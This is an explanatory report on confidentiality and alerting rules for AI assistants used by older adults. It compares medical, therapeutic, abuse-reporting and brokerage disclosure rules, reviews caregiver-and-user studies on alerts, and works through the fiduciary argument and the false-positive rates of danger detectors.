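US health care providers and insurers must follow a privacy rule issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 164.510* (2020) lets a provider tell a relative, a close friend or anyone else the patient identifies about matters directly relevant to that person's involvement in her care or in paying for it. If the patient is available and has capacity, the provider must get her agreement, give her a chance to object, or reasonably infer from the circumstances that she doesn't object. If Ruth brings her daughter into the consulting room and says nothing when the doctor starts discussing Ruth's tablets, the doctor may carry on.

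If Ruth does object, a provider may tell her family only about a serious and imminent threat that they are in a position to lessen, according to *What options do family members of an adult patient with mental illness* from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the rule. The full test is in paragraph (j) of the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 164.512* (2026). The provider must believe in good faith that a person or the public faces a serious and imminent threat to health or safety, and that disclosure is needed to prevent or lessen it. The disclosure must go to someone reasonably able to do so, and must be consistent with other law and ethical standards. Even when these conditions are met, the provider isn't required to disclose.

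This test covers any serious and imminent danger to the patient, while the British guidance covers only violent crime. A doctor who had learned of Wongbandue's plan could have argued that a confused stroke survivor setting out alone at night was in imminent danger, and that his wife could help. The argument is much weaker for Ruth's payments. They directly threaten her money rather than her health or safety, although losing her home might well affect both, and a loss that builds up over months is hard to call imminent.

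HHS proposed to loosen these standards in 2021. According to the law firm Fenwick, the proposal would have replaced "serious and imminent" with "serious and reasonably foreseeable". It would also have replaced professional judgement with a "good faith belief" when providers speak to relatives of patients who lack capacity. The Bazelon Center (2021), which campaigns for the rights of people with mental disabilities, objected to both changes. HHS published the final rule on 19 November 2026, and it takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Providers then have 180 days to comply, according to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026).

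The dispute over "imminent" matters for Ruth whichever wording the amended rule contains. If the payments will cost her the flat and leave her without care, a doctor could perhaps foresee this in March, but it may not be imminent until October. The looser wording would let the doctor call her daughter while there was still money to save, but also while there was still plenty of time to persuade Ruth, help her decide or ask her bank to step in.

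### When the patient lacks capacity

Under British rules, doctors must start by presuming that a patient can make her own decision about disclosure. If she can't, they may disclose information if doing so is of "overall benefit" to her, after considering whether she may regain capacity soon enough to decide for herself, what she has previously said she wants, and what people close to her think.

If Ruth lacks capacity and still says no, the General Medical Council wants her doctor to try to persuade her to let an appropriate person know. If she still refuses, the doctor may give relevant information to an appropriate person or authority. The doctor should tell Ruth first, which gives her a last chance to point out a mistake, for instance that the "stranger" is her nephew. The doctor should also seek the views of an advocate or carer where appropriate, and must record the discussions and the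 reasons. Of the professions here, medicine comes closest to having a written procedure for alerting someone over a person's objection.

The doctor must promptly tell a responsible person or authority about a risk of abuse, neglect or other serious harm, unless doing so would not be of overall benefit to the patient. Doctors who think it would not be should talk to an experienced colleague, and if they decide not to tell anyone, they must write down why. So a doctor who suspects that Ruth lacks capacity and is being cheated must either tell someone or record the reasons for not doing so. The doctor can choose to tell social services rather than her daughter.

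The guidance also lets doctors assume that patients who lack capacity would want those closest to them to know about their general condition, unless the patient has said otherwise. This assumption doesn't cover Ruth's romance, because she has said otherwise and the romance is not really part of her general condition.

The US rule has fewer steps than the British one. If a patient can't agree or object because of incapacity or an emergency, the provider uses professional judgement to decide whether telling a relative is in her best interests. HHS says the relative may be told only what they need to know about her care or payment for it. The rule also covers short-lived incapacity, and HHS's *When does mental illness or another mental condition constitute incapacity* gives temporary psychosis and intoxication as examples. But it has no step for telling the patient beforehand or for considering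 whether the decision could wait until she is better. The British rule seems safer for someone with dementia, whose capacity may return the next morning.

### Tarasoff and danger to other people

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. According to *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026), the clinicians decided that he needed to be confined and notified the campus police orally and in writing. The police found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. He later killed her. Nobody had warned her, and her parents sued.

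In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court ruled that if a therapist determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to a reasonably identifiable person, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. Under California's current statute, therapists can meet this duty by making reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states that now require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, 17 that permit but don't require it, and four that do neither.

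The ruling does not apply directly to Ruth. The professional's silence left Tarasoff exposed to a risk she did not know about and had not accepted. A warning would have let her protect herself, and Poddar's wish for secrecy gave him no right to put her in danger. Patients who endanger only themselves would bear the harm, and they are also the ones who want the secret kept. Warning someone else helps them only if that person then interferes.

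In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), the parents of a young woman who had died by suicide sued her psychiatrist, partly for not warning them. A California appeal court refused to extend the *Tarasoff* duty to warn to self-harm or danger to property, but it allowed that the psychiatrist might be liable for failing to take proper care of his patient. A therapist who hears that a patient is suicidal therefore can't simply do nothing. Telling the parents is one possible response, but *Tarasoff* doesn't require it.

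Ruth's position is unusual because the danger comes from another person, as it did for Tarasoff, but she is also the one asking for secrecy. The closest equivalent of a *Tarasoff* warning is to tell Ruth that the man may be a swindler, which breaks no confidence. *Tarasoff* also shows the limits of reporting to an authority, since the clinicians alerted people who had the power to detain Poddar, and those people let him go.

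Even trained therapists find it hard to predict violence. Lior raises this difficulty in arguing that AI companies might have a duty similar to therapists', possibly extending to self-harm.

### Mandatory reports of abuse

Almost every US state requires at least some people, often including doctors and social workers, to report suspected abuse of vulnerable or older adults. Reports usually go to adult protective services, the state or local agency that investigates such cases and offers help. In Texas, anyone who has cause to believe that a person aged 65 or over, or an adult with a disability, is being abused, neglected or exploited must report it, including professionals whose conversations are normally confidential. Failing to report can be a crime, and people who report in good faith are immune from liability.

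Suppose Ruth's doctor in Texas suspects that the man is exploiting her. The state's definition of exploitation covers a carer, relative or other person with an "ongoing relationship" with the victim, so it isn't obvious whether someone she has only met online counts. If he does, the doctor must report the suspected exploitation even though Ruth objects, and HIPAA allows this. Paragraph (c) of the federal regulation that contains the threat test requires the doctor to tell Ruth promptly about the report, unless telling her would put her at risk of serious harm. The doctor may also choose not to tell a personal representative, such as a guardian, whom the doctor reasonably believes to be responsible for the abuse, if telling them would not be in Ruth's best interests.

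The report goes to the agency, not to Ruth's daughter. Ruth can't stop the agency from hearing about the man, but if an investigator visits and she has capacity, she can generally decline help. Investigators may also talk to relatives, so her daughter could still learn about the romance from their questions.

In Scotland, the Adult Support and Protection Act 2007 requires health boards to notify the council when they believe an adult is at risk of harm and needs protection, even if that adult is competent and objects. Elsewhere in the UK, a doctor with no such legal duty would usually respect a competent patient's refusal. The General Medical Council takes the same approach to domestic violence, where the doctor should put the patient in touch with people who can support her.

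The best argument for mandatory reporting is that people who could help never learn about much of the abuse that happens. The New York State Elder Abuse Prevalence Study (2011) compared what older people told interviewers with the cases known to agencies, and estimated that for every known case, about 24 were unknown. For financial exploitation, the estimate was about 44. These figures don't show that a duty to report would close the gap, or that the people concerned would be better off if it did. A legal duty may still help someone whose abuser would punish her for complaining, because she can truthfully say that the doctor was required to report it.

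The main argument against mandatory reporting is that people stop asking for help. *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence* (Lippy et al., 2020) surveyed more than 2,400 people who had contacted a US domestic violence hotline. Over a third had avoided seeking help because they feared a report, and most of those who had been through one said it had made things worse. Hotline callers aren't a random sample, and partner violence differs from romance fraud. But Ruth has similar reasons to keep quiet, and she could avoid a report by no longer mentioning the man to her doctor. Reporting laws may also find relatively few cases. In a 1991 survey by the US Congress's audit agency, state officials rated public and professional awareness as much more effective than reporting laws at identifying elder abuse.

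### Trusted contacts and held payments

US brokerage firms instead ask customers early on to name someone the firm may contact. FINRA, the industry body that regulates these firms under government supervision, requires them under Rule 4512 to make reasonable efforts to get the name of an adult "trusted contact person" for each individual customer's account. The firm must tell the customer in writing that it may contact this person and disclose information about the account to address possible financial exploitation, to confirm the customer's contact details or health status, or to find out whether someone such as a guardian or attorney acts for her. The customer may decline to name anyone and still open an account.

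Being a trusted contact doesn't give someone power over the customer's money. If Ruth names Joan as her trusted contact, the firm can call Joan when something looks wrong, but Joan can't cancel a withdrawal. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature applies a similar idea to conversations.

FINRA Rule 2165 lets a firm place a temporary hold on a payment out of an account, or on a trade, if the firm reasonably believes that someone is financially exploiting the customer or is about to. The customer must be at least 65, or be a younger adult who the firm reasonably believes has an impairment that makes them unable to protect their own interests. Ruth is 78, so she qualifies without any finding about her capacity. Under the rule, exploitation includes using deception to gain control of her money.

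Suppose she asks her broker to send the man $20,000. The hold works like this:

1. The firm holds the payment and immediately starts an internal review.
2. Within two business days it tells everyone authorised to use the account, normally including Ruth, and her trusted contact about the hold and the reason for it.
3. The hold ends after 15 business days, unless the review supports the firm's suspicion, in which case the firm can add 10 more.
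4. If the firm has reported the matter to a state agency or a court, it can add another 30, making 55 in all. An agency or court can also end or extend the hold.

The firm doesn't have to notify a trusted contact it reasonably believes is involved in the exploitation. A firm dealing with the parents in *DL*, for example, wouldn't have had to notify their son. Only staff in a supervisory, compliance or legal role can authorise the hold, so a junior employee who disapproves of Ruth's romance can't impose one alone.

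A hold resembles Mill's officer stopping the man at the bridge, but a hold of 55 business days, or about 11 weeks, is a much longer interference. Rule 2165 permits holds but doesn't require them. It protects firms only from being found in breach of certain other FINRA rules, so Ruth might still sue if a hold was unjustified.

FINRA doesn't regulate ordinary banks. Their powers come from other laws, some of which go further. A 2017 Texas law requires banks to report to the state when they suspect that a customer who is 65 or over, or has a disability, is being exploited. A bank that makes a report may also notify a third party "reasonably associated" with the customer, unless it suspects that person too. The bank could therefore notify someone Ruth hadn't chosen. In the UK, since October 2024, banks with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud have been able to delay a payment until the end of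 the fourth business day after they receive the order. This doesn't involve telling Ruth's family.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | Trigger | Who hears | How much | Does the person hear about it? | Who answers for mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK doctor, patient has capacity but refuses, risk only to patient | Clear evidence of imminent serious crime, in very exceptional cases | Appropriate person or authority | Minimum necessary | Yes, unless unsafe or impracticable | The doctor, who must record reasons |
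| UK doctor, patient lacks capacity | Overall benefit to the patient | Appropriate person or authority | Relevant information | Yes, beforehand | The doctor, who must record reasons |
| US provider, telling family | No objection, or incapacity and best interests | Relative, friend or other person involved in care | What is directly relevant to their involvement | She can object if available and able; otherwise no set notice | The provider, to HHS |
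| US provider, threat | Serious and imminent threat to health or safety | Someone able to lessen the threat | Minimum necessary | No set notice | The provider, with a presumption of good faith |
| California therapist | Serious danger of violence to an identifiable victim | Victim and police | Enough to convey the threat | No set notice | The therapist, whom the victim's family may sue |
| Abuse report in a US state | Suspected abuse, neglect or exploitation | Protective services | What the report requires | Usually, if a health provider reports | Good-faith reporters are usually immune; silence may bring penalties |
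| US broker | Reasonable belief in financial exploitation | Trusted contact and authorised account users | The hold and its reason | Yes, normally within two business days | The firm, with limited protection |

None of these rules gives relatives a right to confidential information just because they are relatives. Doctors may tell an appropriate person, therapists warn the potential victim, and brokers call whoever the customer named. In each case, the recipient is supposed to be someone who can do something about the danger. An operator that sent every alert to the next of kin would ignore a restriction that most of these professions accept.

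The rules conflict most over competent adults who are being abused. Suppose Ruth had a son who hit her, and she told her doctor but refused to let anyone else know. An English doctor would usually have to keep the secret unless others were at risk or a very serious crime was imminent. A Texas doctor would have to report it to a state agency. The Texas rule is easier to defend than one requiring the doctor to call her family, because the agency can investigate and Ruth can still turn down its help. But it overrides her decision about who should know, and it may discourage her from confiding in doctors.

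A UK doctor should usually not tell anyone about a competent patient who will die without treatment, while a US broker can delay a payment and call a customer's friend over a suspicious withdrawal. Part of the reason is that the patient is making a choice about her own body, whereas the customer may be the victim of a deception. The customer also chose the friend as a contact, and the broker can release the money later. These differences justify a delay quite well, but they are a weaker justification for telling someone Ruth didn't choose, as a Texas bank may.

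Who bears the consequences of a mistake also affects how often professionals speak up. HHS's *What constitutes a “serious and imminent” threat* says the department would not second-guess a health professional's good-faith belief that a threat meets the test. The law shields people who report abuse in good faith and may punish those who stay silent. Under the *Tarasoff* duty, a therapist may have to pay damages for failing to warn. These rules encourage disclosure, and most of the harm from a mistaken disclosure falls on the patient. Professionals hold back partly because they have to be able to justify their judgement, and partly because patients will leave if they talk too much. A company that claimed the same protection for its alerts would need someone qualified to make that judgement, and Ruth would need to know who it was.

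## What do older adults and caregivers want an assistant to disclose?

Regulators and courts wrote the rules for doctors, therapists and brokers with human professionals in mind. Several research teams have asked older people and caregivers what they would want from a machine that has as much information about them as these professionals do. Most participants had never used such a machine, so their answers mainly describe hopes and fears.

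### What people say about an imagined assistant

*Dynamic Agent Affiliation* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examines whom an AI agent should work for when its user's memory is failing. The researchers used a method called speed dating, in which participants react to a series of short storyboards. The 25 storyboards showed situations in which an older person's interests might conflict with a caregiver's. In one, the agent goes with a woman to an appointment, and her son later asks the agent about it. The researchers spoke with 38 people for about an hour each: 18 healthy older adults, 10 in the early stages of cognitive decline, and the caregivers of those 10.

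Healthy participants thought the agent should work for them at first. Both they and participants in cognitive decline expected its loyalty to shift gradually towards caregivers as the user's memory got worse. Participants in decline said they would trade some privacy for safety and for less work for their families. They also wanted the agent to decide as their caregivers would, whereas healthy participants wanted it to decide as they would themselves. Participants with children expected the agent's loyalty to pass to their children, while those without imagined a closer relationship with the agent and were more willing to hand control to it directly.

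The 2025 study by Chang and colleagues, which included the scenes of the locked door and the reported overspending, used the same method. Its groups overlapped, since seven of the 16 "healthy" participants and five of the nine caregivers reported memory problems on a questionnaire. Only one person in the study had a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment, a decline greater than normal ageing brings but short of dementia.

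Participants disagreed about whether an agent should tell family about money problems. A healthy 71-year-old man thought the agent was right to report overspending to a spouse, because things could have turned out worse. Another healthy man, 68, thought an agent "needs to stay out of that". A 69-year-old man with memory problems said that if he ever made such mistakes frequently, "my children need to know". A 71-year-old woman with memory problems thought it would be wise to get an agent before her memory declined, but worried that it would "rat you out" if her children asked how she had been driving.

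Caregivers also wanted to keep some things private. A 20-year-old who looked after a parent feared the bot might repeat something incriminating to the police. Others wanted to control which friends and relatives heard about the person's decline, to protect that person's dignity. Caregivers didn't want to hear everything, either. One wife expected alerts about her husband's driving would only stress her, though she didn't want him to hurt anybody. If Ruth's daughter feels the same way, a message about every odd payment would not help her much.

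### What people hide at home

*Can You Keep a Secret?* (Lee, Deshields and colleagues, 2025) studied what older adults and caregivers already do without an agent, and deliberately didn't ask anyone to imagine one. The researchers interviewed ten pairs three times each, about a week apart, starting with a 90-minute home visit. Each pair was an older adult, aged 64 to 86, who reported cognitive decline beyond normal ageing, and one unpaid caregiver. The researchers asked who helped with what and, on later visits, whether the week's plans had worked out.

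Many of the older adults hid signs of frailty from their adult children but told friends and neighbours about the same needs. One 86-year-old woman uses a power wheelchair and needs help getting dressed because of a catheter. A neighbour comes in each morning to help, other friends fill in, and she leaves her front door unlocked for them. She tries to keep her son from finding out. He has a full-time job and three children, she has always been independent, and he already gets annoyed that she doesn't call him more often.

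An assistant that knew about the unlocked door could easily treat it as a danger and alert her son. He would then learn what she had been hiding, and she might lose the arrangement she relies on to get dressed. Alerting the neighbour would reveal almost nothing, because the neighbour already knows. So it matters a great deal who receives an alert, and a son or daughter may be the worst choice even when the family gets on well.

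Secrecy also harmed these people. They avoided asking for anything that seemed like a lot of work, cancelled medical appointments when getting there was too much effort, and lived in rooms so full that moving around was dangerous. Lee and colleagues think this may hasten the move out of their homes that they were trying to avoid, and suggest that an agent could notice such problems early. It might first send a small practical task to someone nearby, and only later a brief summary to family further away. That order would suit Ruth too, though her friend Joan should not receive anything about the man unless Ruth agrees.

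Caregivers sometimes keep quiet out of kindness. A 64-year-old man proudly showed the researchers his alarms, calendar entries and notes, while his wife mouthed "no". She later told them that he often missed essential things and that she dealt with them without telling him. An assistant that corrected him in front of visitors would have been accurate but unkind.

The study is small, and none of its participants had a dementia diagnosis. Half the pairs were friends or neighbours, and only one was a parent and an adult child. Its findings about parents hiding things from their children therefore come mostly from the parents. Some of the children may already have guessed what their parents were hiding.

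Secrecy may also be part of an assistant's appeal. *Navigating Privacy and Trust* (Larubbio, Grba and Freed, 2025), a short review paper with no participants of its own, cites a study in which older adults saw assistants as a way to get support with drug use, sex, isolation and dementia, which they might not want to discuss with relatives, friends or doctors. Participants in that study also wanted to control whether an assistant repeated private information when someone they didn't trust was nearby. If Ruth talks to the assistant about the man because she doesn't want to talk to her daughter about him, the assistant is much less useful to her if it might tell her daughter.

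### Parents and children disagree about monitoring

Older adults and their adult children can want different things from monitoring. Berridge and Wetle (2019), in *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology*, compared the views of older women and their adult children on location tracking, motion sensors in the home and web cameras. They interviewed 18 clients of Meals on Wheels, a home food delivery service, and 10 adult children, and asked them separately how each device would affect things such as safety, privacy and independence. Berridge (2021) later wrote that the two generations' assessments of all three devices diverged, and told designers to expect priorities that overlap and compete.

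This is probably partly because monitoring benefits one person and burdens another. A camera in the kitchen lets the daughter stop worrying at work, but her mother has to eat breakfast in front of it. Berridge also lists risks that a worried relative might not think of. People may change how they behave because someone is watching, and insurers that learn about risky habits may raise premiums or refuse cover. Children who want a camera may be acting out of concern, and may be right about the danger, but still underestimate what their parents lose by being watched.

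Sharing less detail can sometimes satisfy both the older adult and the caregiver. Li, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy vs. Awareness*, designed a display that shows where in the home a parent is, and compared it with raw video. Such a display lets an adult child see that their mother has got up and gone to the kitchen, but not what she is wearing. Ruth's case offers fewer such compromises. "Your mother is well" would be misleading, and "there is something you should ask her about" would reveal most of the secret.

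### Falls and gambling

People may also want different rules for different dangers. *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) reports on 21 focus groups with 123 people in France, the Netherlands and the UK. Separate groups of older people, relatives and friends who provided care, and paid carers discussed invented cases about a robot that helps someone live at home.

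In one case, 75-year-old Louis falls about once a week. He can usually get up with his robot's help, but he recently lay on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection. While his daughters-in-law were looking after him, they discovered that he used the robot to play online poker and often lost. They took away his walking sticks so that he had to use a frame. They now want the robot to alert them whenever he falls and want the poker site blocked, but Louis refuses both.

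In every kind of group, most people thought the robot should call for help after a bad fall, even if Louis didn't want it to. They usually compromised by giving him time to get up first, and one Dutch carer suggested ten minutes. They would also let him choose who received the alert. It didn't have to be his daughters-in-law, but he had to choose someone. They were much less willing to let the family interfere with his poker playing. Participants thought relatives had no right to obstruct his way of life, even if it cost them their inheritance, though many would accept a limit on his stakes to keep him out of debt.

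Older people tended to think that the older person's wishes should prevail if nobody could find a compromise. Paid carers were less willing to give way, and one would have told Louis that they could not support him at home without the alerts.

Ruth's payments look more like Louis's poker than his falls, because she has the right to risk her own money and an alert would expose part of her private life. But Louis knows he is gambling, while someone may be deceiving Ruth, which could justify interfering more with her payments than with his poker. A fall is also simpler to report, because whoever comes to help only needs to know that Louis is on the floor. A useful message about Ruth's payments would probably have to mention the man.

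These focus groups can't settle what to do when someone has dementia. The robot's designers had in mind people whose memory was starting to fail but who could still think clearly, and participants accepted that losing mental abilities might be a reason to give someone's choices less weight. Draper and Sorell also didn't count how many people held each view, because they wanted to explore opinions.

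### Why the answers differ

People with failing memories accept a good deal of disclosure in the storyboard studies. People much like them, interviewed by Lee and colleagues, make some effort to prevent it, though both groups could be sincere.

The storyboards have people picture a future in which they obviously need help. The man who said his children would need to know was talking about a point he hadn't reached, and the woman with the unlocked door probably doesn't think she has reached it either. In the 2025 study, most healthy participants were confident that they would notice their own decline and act on it. One described her 92-year-old mother-in-law, who knocked off about four side mirrors and stopped driving only when a mechanic refused to inspect her car. A person can therefore sincerely approve of alerts for when things get bad, yet object whenever one is due because they don't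 believe things have got that bad.

Disclosure in a storyboard also has no consequences for the person discussing it. Lee and colleagues' participants feared having to move, and a son who learned how much help his mother needed might start looking at care homes. People's answers may also depend on who is with them. In the 2025 study, people with memory problems discussed the storyboards with their caregivers beside them, and it is awkward to tell your husband that you would rather he didn't know things. Lee and colleagues interviewed people in pairs too, but the children they were hiding things from were mostly absent.

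Not wanting to be a burden may lead older adults either to accept disclosure or to refuse it. People in the 2024 study would give up privacy because an agent could save their families work. The 86-year-old woman kept things from her son to avoid burdening him. She might accept an assistant that spared him a daily phone call to check on her, but reject one that sent him an urgent message during the workday.

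What Ruth has said about her own daughter is better evidence of what she wants than other people's responses to storyboards. The storyboard studies suggest that many people in her position would have agreed to some kind of alert if asked early enough. That is a reason to plan for alerts in advance, but it doesn't mean Ruth has given permission for one.

### People missing from these studies

Few participants had advanced impairment. Everyone in the 2025 study and in the interviews by Lee and colleagues could consent to take part, so neither study included people who can no longer follow a conversation about privacy. Researchers could ask caregivers to speak for these people, as Meng and colleagues did, but caregivers are not a reliable source on whether someone wants information kept from them.

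The people receiving care in these studies were also all old. The youngest in the three American studies of agents and care by Chang, Lee and their colleagues was 60. A man of 30 with an intellectual disability may want something different. His parents may have managed his affairs since he was born, and a secret may be one of the first things he has had to himself. He isn't necessarily declining, so an assistant shouldn't gradually shift its loyalty towards his parents. If he gains confidence and skill, it should tell them less about him each year.

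The idea that an assistant should gradually shift its loyalty to caregivers comes from people who expected to get steadily worse, so designers shouldn't apply it to everyone with a cognitive or psychiatric disability. Someone with bipolar disorder might want an assistant to involve her sister during a manic episode and to stop when it ends. A man with a brain injury might recover for two years and then stay much the same.

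### Should loyalty move to the caregiver?

Even for dementia, people's expectation that loyalty will shift doesn't show that it should. Suppose Ruth's assistant began by working only for her and now works partly for her daughter. If the change was gradual, no one may have told Ruth about it, or she may have forgotten being told. She would keep confiding in the assistant as before, while her daughter received more and more of what she said.

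The shift would also apply to what Ruth has already told the assistant. A human helper who changes employers can refuse to discuss the previous one, but an assistant with a complete record could immediately hand over three years of conversations, including everything Ruth said when she had good reason to think it was private. At the very least, a new arrangement shouldn't give anyone access to old conversations without Ruth's consent.

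A single scale of loyalty also doesn't reflect how capacity varies from one decision to another. If Ruth could no longer manage large payments, moving the assistant's loyalty to her daughter would affect Ruth's friendships as well.

An assistant can take instructions from one person while working for someone else's benefit. If Ruth loses the capacity to manage her money and her daughter has legal authority over it, the assistant can take instructions about payments from the daughter, but it should still work for Ruth. The daughter has to use her authority for Ruth's good, and an assistant that carries out her decisions has no reason to aim at anything else. Participants in the 2024 study seem to have wanted people they trusted to take over difficult decisions. This arrangement gives them much of that, and it doesn't require the assistant to put those people's interests first.

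Their wish for the agent to decide as their caregivers would is harder to accommodate. Following it literally would replace Ruth's values with her daughter's. In the 2025 study, Chang and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead use records of the person's past decisions, which is close to substituted judgment. But some people want their daughter's judgment, even where it differs from their own. If they say so clearly while they have capacity, others can respect that choice.

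Participants without children were the most willing to hand control to the agent, and they are also the least likely to have a relative who would notice if it made a bad decision. An assistant for someone in that position needs an outside check, such as an independent advocate or a friend the person chose.

### The fiduciary argument

London, Razin and colleagues, in *Ethical Issues in Near-Future Socially Supportive Smart Assistants for Older Adults*, argue that loyalty should stay with the user. They want whoever provides such an assistant to be a fiduciary and put the user's interests first, as supporters in Texas must. Their argument goes roughly like this:

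1. The assistant helps with sensitive parts of someone's life, such as their health, plans and relationships.
2. People who rely on this help are vulnerable if the assistant fails them or serves someone else.
3. They can't realistically monitor what the assistant is doing.
4. Help with these features creates fiduciary duties, as it does between doctors and patients.
5. So whoever provides the assistant owes its user fiduciary duties.

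The third step applies especially well to Ruth. She uses the assistant because she can't rely on her memory, but she would have to remember a conversation to check whether the assistant had recorded it correctly. London and colleagues make a similar point about Ann, their invented patient in her seventies. When her doctor brings up her diet again, Ann agrees to see a dietitian by replying, "what do I have to lose?" An assistant that had no information about their earlier talks could miss that she had agreed, and Ann might not remember to correct the record.

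London and colleagues' fourth step requires all three earlier steps together, and an assistant like Ruth's satisfies them all. Depending on something one can't inspect is not sufficient. A driver can't check the software in her brakes, but nobody thinks the carmaker has to put her interests before its own in everything it does, because safety standards and honest advertising are enough. Unlike brakes, an assistant can learn whom its user loves and influence what she decides to do about it.

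The duty would bar the company from steering Ruth towards groceries from its commercial partners, which is one of the dangers London and colleagues describe. They also doubt that a business could ethically make its money from the data such an assistant collects. The company couldn't alert Ruth's daughter mainly to protect itself from a lawsuit, either.

A fiduciary duty to Ruth doesn't require the assistant to keep every secret, and it could support alerting her daughter if that were best for Ruth. Doctors also have fiduciary duties, and they normally let a competent patient refuse treatment even when refusing is bad for her. So the fiduciary argument has to count Ruth's authority over her own life among her interests, or it could become an argument for hard paternalism by a company.

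London and colleagues raise this difficulty but don't settle it. In one example, Ann lets her assistant share medical information with her daughter but not with other relatives. When her daughter is unavailable and Ann, who has become less mobile, needs a lift to an appointment, it is unclear how much the assistant may tell a cousin. It could probably ask the cousin for a lift at ten o'clock without saying why, much as Lee and colleagues' participants told drivers only the time and destination. In another example, the assistant is helping to arrange a visit to Ann's doctor, but she has forbidden it to reveal that she smoked a cigarette. A loyal assistant could urge her to tell the doctor herself.

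### When the daughter buys the device

London and colleagues limit their argument to people who buy and operate their own assistants, and leave assistants set up by children or caregivers for later work. But suppose Ruth's daughter ordered the assistant, chose its settings and pays $20 a month for it. Does the company now owe its loyalty to the daughter?

None of the grounds London and colleagues give depends on who pays, so on those grounds the daughter's paying doesn't change what the assistant owes Ruth. Ruth is still the one who talks about her health and the man, and who gets hurt if the assistant serves somebody else. She is even less able to monitor it, because her daughter has the password. A doctor doesn't owe Ruth less confidentiality because her daughter pays the bill. The daughter may need to know what the service costs and whether it works, but not what her mother says to it.

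The daughter can reasonably reply that she bought the assistant because she was worried about Ruth's safety, not to give her a friend, and that it is useless for that purpose if it doesn't alert her to danger. She may also have come to depend on it. If she has stopped phoning every evening because she expects the assistant to tell her about trouble, and it doesn't, Ruth could be worse off than if she had no assistant.

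The company should therefore tell the daughter, before she pays, exactly what the assistant will report, what it won't, and that Ruth can change this. The daughter can then keep phoning or buy something else. Her reliance on the device gives her a claim to accurate information about the product, but not to information about her mother's love life, just as buying her mother a telephone wouldn't entitle her to listen to the calls.

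Ruth's daughter can harmlessly enter appointments, make the text larger and add the pharmacy's number, provided that Ruth can undo these changes. But Ruth herself should choose any settings that send information about her to somebody else. The assistant should ask her in plain words when her daughter isn't with her, and more than once, because she may forget what she agreed to. *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* (Berridge et al., 2022), whose survey included 496 people over 64, treats control as a person's ongoing ability to decide what information is collected about them and who gets it, which Ruth doesn't gain just by accepting a Christmas present from her daughter.

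Ruth might agree to share quite a lot. She may want her daughter to hear about falls and missed tablets, and may be happy for the device to mention that she is up and about each morning. The company could sell the daughter a useful product on those terms. But it shouldn't sell the device to the daughter as a monitor while introducing it to Ruth as a companion she can tell anything, because Ruth would then be confiding in her daughter without knowing it.

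If Ruth can't understand what the device sends, even with help, buying it still doesn't give her daughter the authority to decide for her. Whoever has that authority would have to consider whether the monitoring is good for Ruth and whether something less intrusive would do. A fall detector in the hall may be easy to justify, but a record of everything she says in the kitchen would be much harder.

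### Can one assistant be Ruth's advocate and her daughter's adviser?

Chang and colleagues (2025) propose an agent that would become both the older person's advocate and the caregiver's adviser as the person's memory declines. They ask how it could balance the two roles.

Participants with memory problems had good reasons to want an advocate. A healthy woman of 73 said her friend's son and lawyer had changed the friend's will without consulting her. The friend was afraid her son would stop loving her if she looked for a new lawyer. The participant thought an agent could object on the friend's behalf, because the son might accuse a boyfriend of wanting the money but could hardly accuse a bot of that. This may be too trusting, since a company can have motives even if its software doesn't. But an advocate that takes the blame for an awkward conversation could be very useful to someone who depends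 on her son.

Several caregivers in the same study wanted to control the agent because they felt ultimately responsible for the person. That is understandable, but an agent that advocates for the person has to be able to disagree with the caregiver, who is sometimes the source of the problem. It would be useless as an advocate if the caregiver could reconfigure it.

Most of the time, the two roles hardly conflict. The assistant can explain to Ruth's daughter how dementia affects memory, or how to raise a difficult subject without humiliating her mother. The roles conflict when good advice depends on Ruth's secret. If the daughter asks why her mother has been so cheerful lately, the most helpful answer is the one Ruth has forbidden the assistant to give. Even general advice can reveal the secret, because the daughter may work it out if the assistant suddenly recommends an article about romance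 scams.

A human adviser in this position would have to withdraw from one of the roles, because people can't choose to forget what they know. With software, the company could instead give the daughter a separate assistant that has no access to Ruth's conversations. If she asked whether her mother was sending money to anyone, it could truthfully say it didn't know, rather than lie or give Ruth away by refusing to answer.

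Ruth could still choose to connect the two assistants, and she would decide what they shared. She might let hers pass on her appointments, or ask it to help her tell her daughter that she has lent someone money and would like advice, without mentioning how she met the person. Her daughter's assistant could then help her daughter respond calmly.

The company that runs both assistants would still hold both sets of conversations. It could combine them at any time, and its staff might feel obliged to if the daughter's questions and Ruth's answers together pointed to a serious danger. The separation is therefore only as reliable as the company's rules about when its staff or software may combine the two sets.

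## How often would alerts be wrong, and whom could they harm?

The company behind Ruth's assistant could have sensible rules about when to contact her daughter and still apply them to the wrong people. Because serious danger is rare among the users of a popular assistant, a detector that classifies almost everyone correctly can be wrong about most of the people it flags.

### An invented example

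Suppose an assistant has 1,000,000 users, and 1,000 of them are in danger in a given week. The company runs a detector over their conversations that flags 90% of the people in danger (its sensitivity is 90%) and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (its specificity is 99%). It would flag 900 people who are in danger and 9,990 who aren't, so only about 8% of its 10,890 flags would be right.

Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations. They confirm 90% of the real cases and dismiss 95% of the false ones, and their errors are independent of the detector's.

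| Stage | People in danger | People not in danger | Share in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Detector flags | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Reviewers confirm | 810 | about 500 | 62% |

With review, most alerts are correct, but the company still sends about 500 false ones. Another 190 people are in danger but get no alert, because the detector misses 100 of them and reviewers dismiss the flags for the other 90.

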